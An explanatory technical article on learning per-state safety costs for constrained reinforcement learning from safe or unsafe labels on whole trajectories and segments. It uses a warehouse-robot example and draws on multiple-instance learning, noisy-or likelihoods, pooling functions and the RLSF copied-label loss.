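# Assigning blame to individual states from unsafe labels on whole trajectories and segments

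## What an unsafe label says about the states inside it

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a simulated car learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward alone is often a poor way to keep the agent safe, so constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, a second signal that measures unsafe behaviour separately from success at the task. Its algorithms need a cost for every step the agent takes, but people who judge safety tend to watch a longer stretch of behaviour and give the whole stretch one label, safe or unsafe. Turning these labels into costs for single steps is a form of credit assignment, which means working out which of many steps produced a result that is visible only for the whole sequence.

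### Why a solver needs a cost at every step

In this section, "state" means the agent's situation at a time step together with the action it takes there, written $(s,a)$, because the same spot can be harmless at walking pace and dangerous at full speed. A trajectory is the full sequence of states in one episode. A segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory that receives one label. Its length $k$ is measured in time steps and can range from a single state to the whole trajectory. A cost function $c(s,a)$ gives each state a penalty, here 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

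These pieces come together in the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the problem that most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning set out to solve:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le c_{\max}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), $r$ is the reward, and $c_{\max}$ is the threshold, the largest expected total cost allowed. Many versions also give later steps less weight, which doesn't affect the argument below. If safe states cost 0 and unsafe states cost 1, the second sum counts the unsafe states. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) test their method with a threshold of 0 on some simulated tasks and 40 on others. A threshold of 40 allows an average of up to 40 unsafe states per episode.

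The constraint sums the costs of individual steps. PPO-Lagrangian, a common solver, in effect multiplies each step's cost by a weight and subtracts the result from that step's reward. It raises the weight while the average total cost is above the threshold. The agent learns to avoid states that carry a cost, so if the cost function marks the wrong states, the agent learns to avoid those, and a higher weight makes it avoid them more strongly.

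Writing a good cost function by hand is difficult. Chirra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to anticipate every aggressive lane change and risky overtake and account for all the other vehicles. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, add that the numerical values are hard to get right even for someone who knows roughly what safe behaviour looks like. Costs can instead be learned from expert demonstrations, but that needs an expert who can perform the task, and a human cannot easily show a robot with a very different body how to move. Recognising an unsafe pattern in a recorded trajectory is easier than writing a cost function or demonstrating the task.

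An evaluator must make 1,000 judgments to label every state in a 1,000-step episode, but only one to label the whole trajectory. Chirra and colleagues therefore show the evaluator the full trajectory, cut it into segments, and ask for one binary label per segment. They prefer binary labels to numerical ones because people find them more intuitive and, according to earlier research they cite, give them more consistently.

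### Two rules for labelling

An evaluator needs a rule that turns a stretch of behaviour into one verdict. The British driving test combines two. According to the government page *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate fails for a single serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones, called driving faults.

The serious fault is an everyday case of the any-unsafe-state rule, under which a segment is unsafe if at least one of its states is unsafe. The tally of minor faults is a case of the accumulated-cost rule, under which a trajectory is unsafe once its total cost passes a threshold $b$. In symbols:

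$$\text{any-unsafe-state: unsafe} \iff \sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\ge 1 \qquad\qquad \text{accumulated-cost: unsafe} \iff \sum_t c(s_t,a_t) > b$$

With costs of 0 and 1, setting $b=0$ turns the accumulated-cost rule into the any-unsafe-state rule, but the two rules support different conclusions about which states are to blame. In a driving test, one serious fault is enough for failure. A sixteenth minor fault also brings failure, but it is no worse than the fifteen before it, so no single moment accounts for the result. The examiner tells candidates which faults they made, but a candidate told only "failed" would not know whether the cause was one serious fault or many minor ones.

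Chirra and colleagues instruct their evaluator to use the any-unsafe-state rule. They considered letting the verdict depend on the number of unsafe states or on the evaluator's own judgement, but rejected both because human labels would probably become less consistent. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses an accumulated measure instead, because harm can depend on the amount of a behaviour. For example, a car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but how much is acceptable depends on speed, weather and what is on the road. In this setting, the learner knows neither the cost function nor $b$.

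The labelling threshold $b$ applies to a single trajectory, while the CMDP's $c_{\max}$ limits the average over all the policy's trajectories. On some tasks, Chirra and colleagues label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state, yet the policy may visit 40 unsafe states per episode and still satisfy its constraint.

Both rules, as given here, also assume that each state has its own cost, regardless of what came before it. Low and Kumar drop that assumption. They count a trajectory as safe only if every shorter stretch inside it is safe, so a trajectory can be unsafe because of a pattern of states even if no single state in it is unsafe. The rest of this argument uses the any-unsafe-state rule, under which an unsafe label always means that at least one state is unsafe.

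### Safe labels carry more information than unsafe ones

Suppose a segment contains three different states. Each can be safe or unsafe, so there are eight possible cost functions for the three. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a safe label leaves only the one in which all three states have cost 0, while an unsafe label rules out only that one and leaves the other seven. For $k$ different states, a safe label leaves 1 of the $2^k$ possibilities and an unsafe label leaves $2^k-1$.

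So a safe label means that every state in the segment is safe, while an unsafe label means only that at least one is unsafe. An unsafe state therefore occurs only in segments labelled unsafe, whereas a safe state can occur in both kinds. But this depends on the labelling rule. Under the accumulated-cost rule, a safe label doesn't show that any state is safe, just as a candidate can pass the driving test after making fifteen faults.

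Machine-learning researchers have studied the same situation since the 1990s as multiple-instance learning, which means learning to classify single items when only groups of items ("bags") have labels. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced it with a story about a locksmith who wants to know what shape a key must have to open an office's supply room. Every member of the office staff has a key that opens the room, but they hand over their whole key chains without pointing out the right key. The locksmith knows that each of these chains holds at least one key that works, and that none of the keys on a chain from another business does.

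A molecule can fold into many shapes, and it has an effect, such as smelling of musk, if one or a few of those shapes fit a receptor. An experiment shows whether the molecule is active but not which shape was responsible. On two collections of about a hundred molecules each, algorithms that ignored this ambiguity performed very poorly, while an algorithm that tried to identify the responsible shapes got 89 percent of its musk predictions right.

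In the terms of multiple instance learning, a segment is a bag, a state is an instance, and "unsafe" is the positive label. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, calls the counterpart of the any-unsafe-state rule the standard assumption. It contrasts this with collective assumptions, under which several instances together make the bag positive. Its example is a traffic jam, which a photograph of a road shows only if it contains many cars. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) describes a threshold-based version, in which a bag is positive if some kind of instance occurs at least a set number of times. This is close to the accumulated-cost rule.

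Most multiple-instance methods aim to label new bags, but a CMDP solver needs labels for instances, and a classifier can be good at one task and bad at the other. Carbonneau and colleagues describe a classifier that wrongly marks 1 percent of the instances in every negative bag as positive. It labels 99 percent of those instances correctly but mislabels every negative bag, because a single instance marked positive makes the whole bag positive. A classifier can also label every bag correctly while picking the wrong instances inside the positive ones, and their survey reports that the best method for bags is rarely the best for instances.

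### Reasoning from labels to a state

In a small example, a warehouse robot can be in one of four states: driving along an aisle, waiting at a dock, climbing a ramp, or driving along the open edge of a platform. Only the edge is unsafe, because the robot can fall there. An evaluator watches 100 segments and labels them by the any-unsafe-state rule. Each segment visits its listed states once.

| Number of segments | States visited | Label |
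|---|---|---|
| 50 | aisle, dock | safe |
| 20 | aisle, ramp | safe |
| 30 | aisle, ramp, edge | unsafe |

A learner can find the unsafe state from this table alone. Dietterich and colleagues give a test for whether an answer is consistent with the labels. Restated for states, a cost function passes if it marks every state in every safe segment as safe and at least one state in every unsafe segment as unsafe. Four states allow sixteen cost functions. The 50 aisle-and-dock segments are safe, so the aisle and the dock have cost 0, and four cost functions remain. The 20 aisle-and-ramp segments are safe, so the ramp has cost 0 too, and two remain: one where the edge is safe and one where it is unsafe. Since the aisle and the ramp are safe, the unsafe state in the 30 unsafe segments must be the edge.

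Three labels, one from each row of the table, would have been enough for this. The other 97 are logically redundant, but they matter to a method that works by counting.

### When two states always occur together

Without the 20 aisle-and-ramp segments, 80 remain, of which 50 are safe and contain aisle and dock, and 30 are unsafe and contain aisle, ramp and edge. The aisle and the dock are still known to be safe because they appear in safe segments. At least one of ramp and edge must be unsafe, but three cost functions now fit every label: only the ramp is unsafe, only the edge is unsafe, or both are.

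| States with cost 1 | Labels it reproduces, all 100 segments | Labels it reproduces, 80 segments |
|---|---|---|
| edge only (the truth) | 100 | 80 |
| ramp only | 80 | 80 |
| ramp and edge | 80 | 80 |

No method can separate the ramp from the edge using these labels alone. In each of the 80 segments, the robot visits either both or neither. Because the any-unsafe-state rule ignores order, swapping the two names throughout leaves the data set unchanged. Any evidence against the edge is therefore equally evidence against the ramp, and thirty thousand more segments of the same two kinds would not change that. A method that blames only one of them has used something other than the labels, such as a random starting point or an assumption that states with similar sensor readings have similar costs. Such an assumption may be sensible or wrong, and the labels don't show which.

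Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, describe the same problem with photographs. A learner must work out what a spoon is from pictures labeled as having a spoon or not. If every picture with a spoon also has a fork, and no other picture has a fork, the labels can't distinguish spoons from forks. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, note that the learner can rule out the fork if it is guaranteed to see pictures with a fork and no spoon. In the warehouse, the 20 aisle-and-ramp segments serve as those pictures.

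Their formal condition requires a number $\gamma>0$ such that every safe item, whenever it occurs, is in a negative bag with probability at least $\gamma$. In the full warehouse data, the share of occurrences in safe segments is 70 out of 100 for the aisle, 50 out of 50 for the dock, and 20 out of 50 for the ramp, so the condition holds with $\gamma=0.4$. Without the 20 safe segments that contain the ramp, its share drops to 0 out of 30 and no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the condition.

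When the condition holds, Doran and Ray prove that a learner can recover accurate labels for single items, and the number of examples that their proof requires grows slightly faster than $1/\gamma$. If the ramp turned up in safe segments one time in 25 instead of two times in five, that number would rise a little more than tenfold. Learning therefore becomes difficult well before the two states are impossible to separate. The strategy behind the proof is close to the reasoning by hand above. It accepts every safe label, then disagrees with as few of the unsafe ones as possible. On the 80 segments, it would mark both ramp and edge as unsafe.

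The weaker requirement that the feedback cover every state is not enough. Chirra and colleagues assume in their analysis that each state occurs somewhere in the feedback. They expect that enough samples will distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, because a safe state will receive both safe and unsafe labels. The 80 segments cover all four states, but the ramp never receives a safe label in them, and more samples of the same kind would not change that.

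The robot's behavior depends on which of the three cost functions the solver receives. If ramp and edge both carry a cost, the robot stays off the edge but also avoids the ramp unnecessarily, and may lose a useful route. If only the ramp carries a cost, the robot is safe as long as the ramp is the only way to the edge. If a lift is added to the platform, the policy can drive along the edge without incurring a cost. Checking this cost function against the labels would not have revealed the problem, because it reproduced all 80 of them.

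New behaviour can help determine whether the ramp, the edge or both are unsafe, but some segments are more informative than others. If the robot climbs the ramp and turns back before the edge, the safe label on that segment shows that the ramp is safe, so the edge must be unsafe. If the robot reaches the edge by lift, the unsafe label shows that the edge is unsafe, but the ramp could still be safe or unsafe.

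### Limits of the data and errors of the method

A method can learn the wrong cost for the ramp for two reasons, which call for different remedies. With the 80 segments, the labels do not determine the ramp's cost, and only other segments can. With all 100, only one cost function reproduces every label, so a method that still blames the ramp has made a mistake. Such mistakes are common in practice. For example, a method may copy each segment's label to all of its states and then take the majority label for each state. It will call the ramp unsafe, because the ramp occurs in 30 unsafe segments and only 20 safe ones, even though one safe label is enough to show that the ramp is safe. In a warehouse with four states, counting the cost functions that fit all the labels distinguishes the two cases. Nobody can make that count for the continuous states of a real robot, and an error in the learned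 costs does not by itself show which case applies.

The strict logic relies on every label being correct. Suppose the evaluator looks away once and marks one of the 30 aisle-ramp-edge segments as safe. That label implies that the edge and every other state in the segment are safe, so no state is left to explain the other 29 unsafe labels, and no cost function fits the data. Chirra and colleagues simulate their evaluator with a script that knows the true costs, but they acknowledge that feedback from real people is often noisy. A usable method has to let many labels outweigh a single bad one. The natural way is to give each state a probability of being safe and look for the probabilities that make the observed labels most likely.

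## Fitting per-state costs with the exact likelihood of the labels

Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that the state at step $t$ is safe. Each state is either safe or unsafe, so $p_t$ represents the learner's uncertainty. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the probabilities that make the observed labels most likely.

### From states to labels

Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a segment is safe only if all of its states are safe. If the learner's doubts about different states are independent, the probability of a safe label is a product over the $k$ states in the segment:

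$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_t$$

An unsafe label has probability $1-P$. The learner minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of each label, summed over all segments. Each segment contributes one of two terms:

$$\text{safe label: } -\log P=-\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log p_t\qquad\qquad \text{unsafe label: } -\log(1-P)$$

A term is zero when the model gives the observed label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Chirra and colleagues write down this loss for safety labels and convert probabilities to costs by assigning cost 1 to every state with $p_t$ below one half. Multiple-instance learning researchers call the loss formula "noisy-or". For a segment of one state, the loss is the usual one for training a classifier.

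The likelihood is exact only if the independence assumption holds. If the robot crosses the same stretch of edge twice in one segment, both visits are safe or both are unsafe, but the product counts the uncertainty about that stretch twice. The assumption does no harm in a segment of three different states, but it matters a great deal in long segments.

### The warehouse solution

Let $a$, $d$, $r$ and $e$ be the probabilities that the aisle, dock, ramp and edge are safe. In the total loss over the 100 labelled segments, the first three coefficients count the safe segments in which each state appears, and the last counts the unsafe segments:

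$$L=-70\log a-50\log d-20\log r-30\log(1-a\,r\,e)$$

None of the four terms can be negative, so the loss is zero only if all of them are zero. The first three require $a=d=r=1$. The fourth then becomes $-30\log(1-e)$, which is zero only at $e=0$. The unique minimum therefore gives the edge cost 1 and the other three states cost 0. The 30 unsafe labels made the majority vote wrong about the ramp. Here they add nothing to the loss once $e=0$, whatever the value of $r$, so nothing opposes the 20 safe labels, which push $r$ to 1.

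Without the 20 aisle-and-ramp segments, the ramp's own term disappears:

$$L=-50\log a-50\log d-30\log(1-a\,r\,e)$$

Any solution with $a=d=1$ and either $r=0$ or $e=0$ now has zero loss, so the likelihood, like the strict logic, cannot distinguish the ramp from the edge.

The likelihood does solve the problem of a single wrong label, which left the strict logic with no answer at all. If the evaluator marks one of the 30 aisle-ramp-edge segments as safe, the loss becomes

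$$L=-71\log a-50\log d-21\log r-\log e-29\log(1-a\,r\,e)$$

The minimum is at $a=d=r=1$ and $e=1/30$, with a loss of about 4.4. The edge's probability of being safe now equals the share of its segments that the evaluator marked safe, which is still far below one half.

### How an unsafe label acts on each state

A learner with many states cannot solve for the minimum by hand. It follows the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change that each label calls for. Let $S=\sum_t\log p_t$, so that $P=e^{S}$. The derivative of the unsafe term with respect to $S$ is

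$$\frac{d}{dS}\big[-\log(1-e^{S})\big]=\frac{e^{S}}{1-e^{S}}=\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Each $\log p_t$ enters $S$ with coefficient 1, so the derivative with respect to every $\log p_t$ is also $P/(1-P)$. An unsafe label lowers the log-probability of all its states with equal strength, whether they are safe or not. A safe label has derivative $-1$ and raises the log-probability of all its states with strength 1. The label on a single segment therefore can't distinguish the edge from the aisle, and any difference between them comes entirely from the other segments in which each state appears.

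With $g=P/(1-P)$ for the unsafe segments, the net upward push on each log-probability in the warehouse is:

| State | Net upward push | All four at 0.9 ($g=2.69$) | All four at 0.5 ($g=0.14$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aisle | $70-30g$ | −10.7 | 65.7 |
| dock | $50$ | 50 | 50 |
| ramp | $20-30g$ | −60.7 | 15.7 |
| edge | $-30g$ | −80.7 | −4.3 |

If all four states start at 0.9, the ramp's probability falls at first, along with the edge's. The ramp's probability recovers once $P$ drops below 0.4, because $30g$ is then smaller than 20. Nothing raises the edge's probability, so it keeps falling, and $P$ falls too. As $P$ approaches 0, the unsafe labels stop lowering the probabilities of the aisle and the ramp, because one clearly unsafe state is enough to explain those labels.

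The loss is also convex in the log-probabilities, since the second derivative of the unsafe term, $P/(1-P)^2$, is always positive. If each state has its own adjustable number, the learner therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. This guarantee is lost with a neural network because its states share parameters.

Networks also add an asymmetry between states. They usually produce $p_t$ by squashing an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1, and the derivative with respect to that score is $(1-p_t)\,P/(1-P)$. The gradient on the score is therefore five times as large for a state at 0.5 as for a state at 0.9 in the same segment. In the 80-segment data, where the labels don't settle the blame between ramp and edge, this amplifies a small initial difference until the blame falls on whichever state started with the lower $p_t$.

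### Five hundred steps

The factor $P/(1-P)$ itself becomes the problem in long segments. The table shows an unsafe segment of 500 states, all with the same probability of being safe.

| $p_t$ of every state | $P$ | Loss for the unsafe label | Gradient $P/(1-P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 0.9 | $1\times10^{-23}$ | $1\times10^{-23}$ | $1\times10^{-23}$ |
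| 0.5 | $3\times10^{-151}$ | $3\times10^{-151}$ | $3\times10^{-151}$ |

When each state has a 0.99 probability of being safe, the model gives the unsafe label a probability of 99.3 percent. The loss and its gradient are nearly zero, and the resulting cost function marks no state in the segment as unsafe. An untrained network typically starts near 0.5, where unsafe labels have no effect.

Chirra and colleagues checked this behaviour by taking a few gradient steps on the exact loss and plotting the size of the gradient. They used one label per trajectory, which in their benchmark tasks means 500 or 1,000 states per label. The gradient began large, then quickly vanished or exploded. The gradient of the loss they use instead remained stable.

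The table suggests that only the safe segments affect training at the start, and that each one raises the network's outputs for 500 states at once. Because the network generalises, its outputs for states in unsafe segments seem to rise too, until $P$ is close to 1 and the unsafe labels suddenly produce very large gradients. The experiment shows that ordinary training on this loss is unstable at these lengths, but it covers only a few steps and does not test whether a better starting point would help. For example, a network that starts at 0.9986 for every state has $P\approx 0.5$ and a gradient of about 1 on a 500-state segment.

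Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Single-precision numbers, which are common in neural-network training, cannot represent anything below about $10^{-45}$, so a computer rounds $3\times10^{-151}$ to zero. At the other end, a probability of $1-10^{-8}$ rounds to exactly 1, which makes $1-P$ zero and the loss infinite. *A Multiclass Multiple Instance Learning Method with Exact Likelihood* (2018) describes the standard remedy, which is to work with logarithms throughout. For two positive numbers $x>y$, it uses

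$$\log(x-y)=\log x+\log\big(1-\exp(\log y-\log x)\big)$$

Setting $x=1$ and $y=P$ gives $\log(1-P)=\log(1-e^{S})$, so the program adds the $\log p_t$ instead of multiplying hundreds of small numbers. Five hundred states with $p_t=0.5$ give $S=-346.6$, which causes no numerical trouble. Five hundred states with $p_t=1-10^{-8}$ give $S=-5\times10^{-6}$ and a finite loss of about 12.2, provided the program computes $1-e^{S}$ with a routine that is accurate near zero.

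Computing with logarithms removes the false zeros and infinities but doesn't change the true gradient. At 0.5 the gradient is $3\times10^{-151}$, which is too small to train a network. At $1-10^{-8}$ it is about 200,000, which is large enough to destabilise training.

### The same failure in speech and sound

Speech researchers met this problem when they tried to locate sounds in time using labels on whole recordings. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained a speech recogniser on 206 hours of talks, using labels that listed only which phonemes occurred in each utterance. They compared noisy-or with a simpler rule that takes the highest score of any frame (a short slice of audio) as the utterance's score. The phoneme error rate on the test set was 40.7 percent with the maximum rule and 91.5 percent with noisy-or,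 which produced mostly blank output. A conventional system whose training labels also gave the order of the phonemes had an error rate of 14.9 percent.

They trace the failure to two properties of the product. First, noisy-or penalises misses only lightly. One phoneme had a probability of only 0.02 in each of 130 frames, but together these gave a probability of 0.93 that it was present, so training did little to raise the probability in any frame. Second, noisy-or penalises false alarms heavily. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so a mistaken peak usually spans several of them, and the product penalises every one. A seven-frame peak with a loss of about 15.5 under the maximum rule would have had a loss of at least 48 under noisy-or.

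In the warehouse, the leniency appears when the robot stays on the edge for many steps. Suppose it spends 100 steps there in each unsafe segment. At $e=0.9$, the product over those steps is already about 0.00003, so the unsafe labels are almost fully explained while the edge still counts as safe. The loss is lowest at exactly $e=0$, but lowering $e$ from 0.9 to 0 barely reduces it.

A second experiment shows that a good fit to whole recordings can hide this. On a task with 17 vehicle and warning sounds, Wang and colleagues found the two rules about equal at naming the sounds in a ten-second recording, with F1 scores (a balance of precision and recall) of 50.1 for the maximum and 49.6 for noisy-or. But noisy-or was worse at locating the sounds, with an F1 of 40.9 against 45.8 for the maximum, even after the researchers tuned the thresholds for both rules on the test data. They conclude that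 the product is suited only to small bags.

### Other ways to score a segment

The product is a pooling function, a rule that combines the scores of single states into a score for the segment. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) explains that the pooling function divides responsibility among the instances (here, states), and that each receives gradient in proportion to its share. The maximum assigns all responsibility to one instance, the average assigns equal shares, and softmax weighting lies in between.

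*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives the gradients of five alternative pooling functions. The table restates them for states, where $q_t=1-p_t$ is the probability that state $t$ is unsafe. The last column gives the score that a correct cost function would receive on a segment with one unsafe state among 500. This score should be 1, because a segment is unsafe if any of its states is unsafe.

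| Pooling | Segment score | Effect of an unsafe label | Score with 1 unsafe state in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| product (noisy-or) | $1-\prod(1-q_t)$ | raises every $q_t$, equally in $\log p_t$ | 1 |
| maximum | $\max q_t$ | raises the highest $q_t$ only | 1 |
| average | $\frac1k\sum q_t$ | raises every $q_t$ equally | 0.002 |
| linear softmax | $\sum q_t^2/\sum q_t$ | raises each $q_t$ above half the segment score, lowers the rest | 1 |
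| exponential softmax | $\sum q_te^{q_t}/\sum e^{q_t}$ | raises every $q_t$, higher ones more | 0.005 |
| attention | $\sum w_tq_t/\sum w_t$ | raises every $q_t$ in proportion to a learned weight $w_t$ | depends on $w_t$ |

Averaging treats a segment as only as unsafe as its average state, which contradicts the labelling rule. With averaging, the correct cost function gives an unsafe segment a score of 0.002, so training can reduce the loss only by raising the scores of safe states. Exponential softmax has nearly the same defect at this segment length.

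The maximum agrees with the labelling rule, but it can settle on the wrong state. Suppose the ramp starts with $q=0.5$, the edge with 0.4, and the aisle and dock lower. The ramp has the highest score in all 30 unsafe segments and in its 20 safe ones, so it receives the gradient from all 50 and settles at $q=0.6$. The edge receives none and stays at 0.4. The cost function then marks the ramp as unsafe and the edge as safe, with a loss of 33.7 where zero is possible. The product avoids this error from the same starting point because it always gives the edge a gradient too. Random variation between training batches may also move the maximum away from this solution, but that isn't guaranteed.

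With attention, training can fit a safe segment's label by shifting weight onto low-scoring states. High-scoring states then get little weight and little correction, so the model still treats them as unsafe, even though the label means every state in the segment is safe.

The errors of the five functions on the vehicle and warning sounds matched this analysis. The maximum missed too much, with a recall of 27.7 percent for location, while the average, exponential softmax and attention raised too many false alarms. Linear softmax had the lowest error rate and the best location F1, at 43.7 against 35.4 for the maximum. When Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on two million recordings, the average and exponential softmax had slightly higher F1 scores than linear softmax but still made more errors overall. These recordings had about 100 frames each, so the ranking may not carry over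 to 1,000-step trajectories.

A different attempt at the vanishing gradient comes from the detection of manipulated videos, where a few altered frames make a whole video fake. *Sharp Multiple Instance Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* (2020) derives the same gradient as above, shows that it tends to zero as the predicted probability for the whole video approaches 1, and replaces the product with

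$$q=\frac{1}{1+\prod_t\left(\frac{1}{q_t}-1\right)}$$

The formula's gradient stays nonzero where the old one vanishes. But the formula multiplies the odds of the individual frames, so states that are confidently scored as safe can outweigh an unsafe one. A segment whose aisle, ramp and edge have $q$ values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99 would get an overall score of 0.01, which means almost certainly safe, even though the any-unsafe-state rule makes it almost certainly unsafe.

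### Numeric labels and memory

Reinforcement-learning researchers first used the multiple-instance view for rewards rather than costs. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict a reward for each step from labels that gave each trajectory's total reward. They minimised the squared difference between the sum of the predictions and the label. The sum avoids the product's problem with length. If the model has no memory, its gradient is again the same for every step, so only differences between trajectories can separate one step from another.

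They were mainly interested in rewards that depend on the past. In one task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the state records only the agent's position. They compared a model without memory to three models built on an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. A program with access to the true rewards supplied the labels.

| Model, key task | Error in total reward | Error in reward per step |
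|---|---|---|
| no memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, predicts the total directly | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, sums predicted step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, sums step rewards and also sees the current state directly | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The LSTM that predicted the total directly did so most accurately, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. Early and colleagues had to reconstruct these step rewards afterwards from the change in the predicted total at each step. Models trained through explicit step rewards had per-step errors five to ten times smaller. Agents trained on the last model in the table came closest to matching those trained with the true rewards, and outperformed them on two of the five tasks.

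The models also tolerated a good deal of label noise. The researchers generally had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels between trajectories before the best model did as badly as the memoryless one did on clean labels. But these labels were numeric totals, which contain far more information than a verdict of safe or unsafe, so the results are only weak evidence of how well binary labels would work.

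### Finding the wrong step in a chain of reasoning

The any-unsafe-state rule also applies to language models that solve mathematics problems in several steps. Checking the final answer is easy, but having a person check each step is expensive. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong, and use only the correctness of the final answer to train a model that scores each step.

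They score prefixes instead of separate steps. A prefix counts as wrong if it contains an error anywhere, so every prefix after the first mistake is also wrong. This makes the instances strongly dependent, and standard pooling fails. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model can fit the label with that prefix's score alone, whatever scores it gives the earlier ones. This happened when they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with the maximum rule. On wrong solutions, its scores stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. During training, its ability to find errors improved at first and then collapsed. Attention could fail in the same way by putting all its weight on the last prefix. The product doesn't prevent this either, since a model that flags only the final prefix of every wrong solution achieves zero loss.

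Their replacement takes a weighted average of the prefix scores:

$$\hat q=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_tq_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{q_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j}e^{q_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. The formula approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ nears zero and the average as $\alpha$ grows. In a wrong solution with ten prefixes and $\alpha=0.2$, flagging only the last prefix gives a score of 0.94, while flagging the last five gives 0.99. The loss therefore rewards the model for flagging the earlier wrong prefixes too. Raising $\alpha$ strengthens this reward, but it also increases the reward for flagging correct prefixes that occur in wrong solutions.

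The paper proves that the true labels uniquely minimize the loss if $\alpha$ is small enough and safe instances do not occur too much more often in positive bags than in negative ones. This condition on safe instances is essentially Doran and Ray's requirement. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum. Jia and colleagues hold the weights $w_t$ fixed when they compute the gradient, because otherwise an early mistake reinforces itself, as high-scoring prefixes gain still more and low-scoring ones can move in the wrong direction. Holding the weights fixed raised the average score from 62.5 to 64.3 in a controlled comparison.

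These scores come from ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Each score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy at finding that step in wrong solutions and the accuracy at finding no error in correct ones. In the main experiments, the method was trained on 445,000 solutions with answer labels only. It averaged 37.6 with a three-billion-parameter model, against 30.9 for the best competing method, and 40.2 with the seven-billion-parameter one, against 38.1. With the larger model, it led on the two easier parts of the benchmark but trailed on the two harder ones. The researchers chose $\alpha=1$ using one of the four parts, so the average slightly favours their method.

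Another test is closer to the unsafe-state problem because its labels followed the any-error rule exactly. The researchers built these labels from human judgements of each step, then discarded the step labels. With $\alpha=0.2$, the method averaged 64.3, nearly matching a model trained on every step label. The researchers also replaced 20 percent of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labelled correct, which is the same kind of mistake an evaluator makes by overlooking an unsafe state. The score fell only to 62.0.

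A cost function that takes only the current state as input avoids the last-prefix problem, because the final state of a trajectory does not contain the earlier ones. The problem returns if the cost model has a memory of the whole trajectory, as in TraCeS, which also fits a product of per-step terms. Long trajectories pose a separate problem. The solutions in these experiments typically had fewer than a few dozen steps, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether their pooling works on hundreds. With $\alpha=0.2$ and one unsafe state among 500, a perfectly correct cost function would give an unsafe segment a score of only 0.23. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 raises the score to almost 1, but then nearly all the gradient again goes to a single state.

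## Fitting per-state costs by copying the segment's label to every state

When one label covers 500 or 1,000 states, the exact loss gives an untrained network almost no gradient from the unsafe segments. Chirra and colleagues replace it with a simpler copied-label loss, which gives every state its segment's label and trains an ordinary classifier on single states. This loss, the core of their algorithm Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), has stable gradients at any segment length, but its optimum can differ from that of the exact loss, as it does in the warehouse.

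### One substitution

Under the any-unsafe-state rule, an unsafe label has probability $1-\prod_t p_t$, where $p_t$ is again the estimated probability that the state at step $t$ is safe. RLSF puts $\prod_t(1-p_t)$ in its place:

$$-\log\Big(1-\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_t\Big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad-\log\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-p_t)=-\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log(1-p_t)$$

This method replaces the probability that at least one state in the segment is unsafe with the probability that all of them are. That would match an evaluator who calls a segment unsafe only when every state in it is unsafe, which is not how people label. The replacement is easier to compute because the logarithm of a product is a sum, so each state gets its own term.

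The loss for safe segments was already a sum and doesn't change. Each state therefore contributes $-\log p_t$ if its segment is safe and $-\log(1-p_t)$ if its segment is unsafe. This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two-class classifiers.

If the network applies a sigmoid to an unbounded score to get $p_t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that score is $p_t$ under an unsafe label and $-(1-p_t)$ under a safe one. Both stay between −1 and 1 at every segment length. In an unsafe segment of 500 states, each with $p_t = 0.5$, the derivative for each state is 0.5, compared with about $10^{-151}$ under the exact loss.

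The drawback of this stability is that every unsafe label keeps lowering the ramp's probability, however clear it is that the edge is unsafe, because the ramp's term in the copied-label loss contains no other state. Under the exact loss, the unsafe labels stop lowering the ramp's probability once the edge accounts for them.

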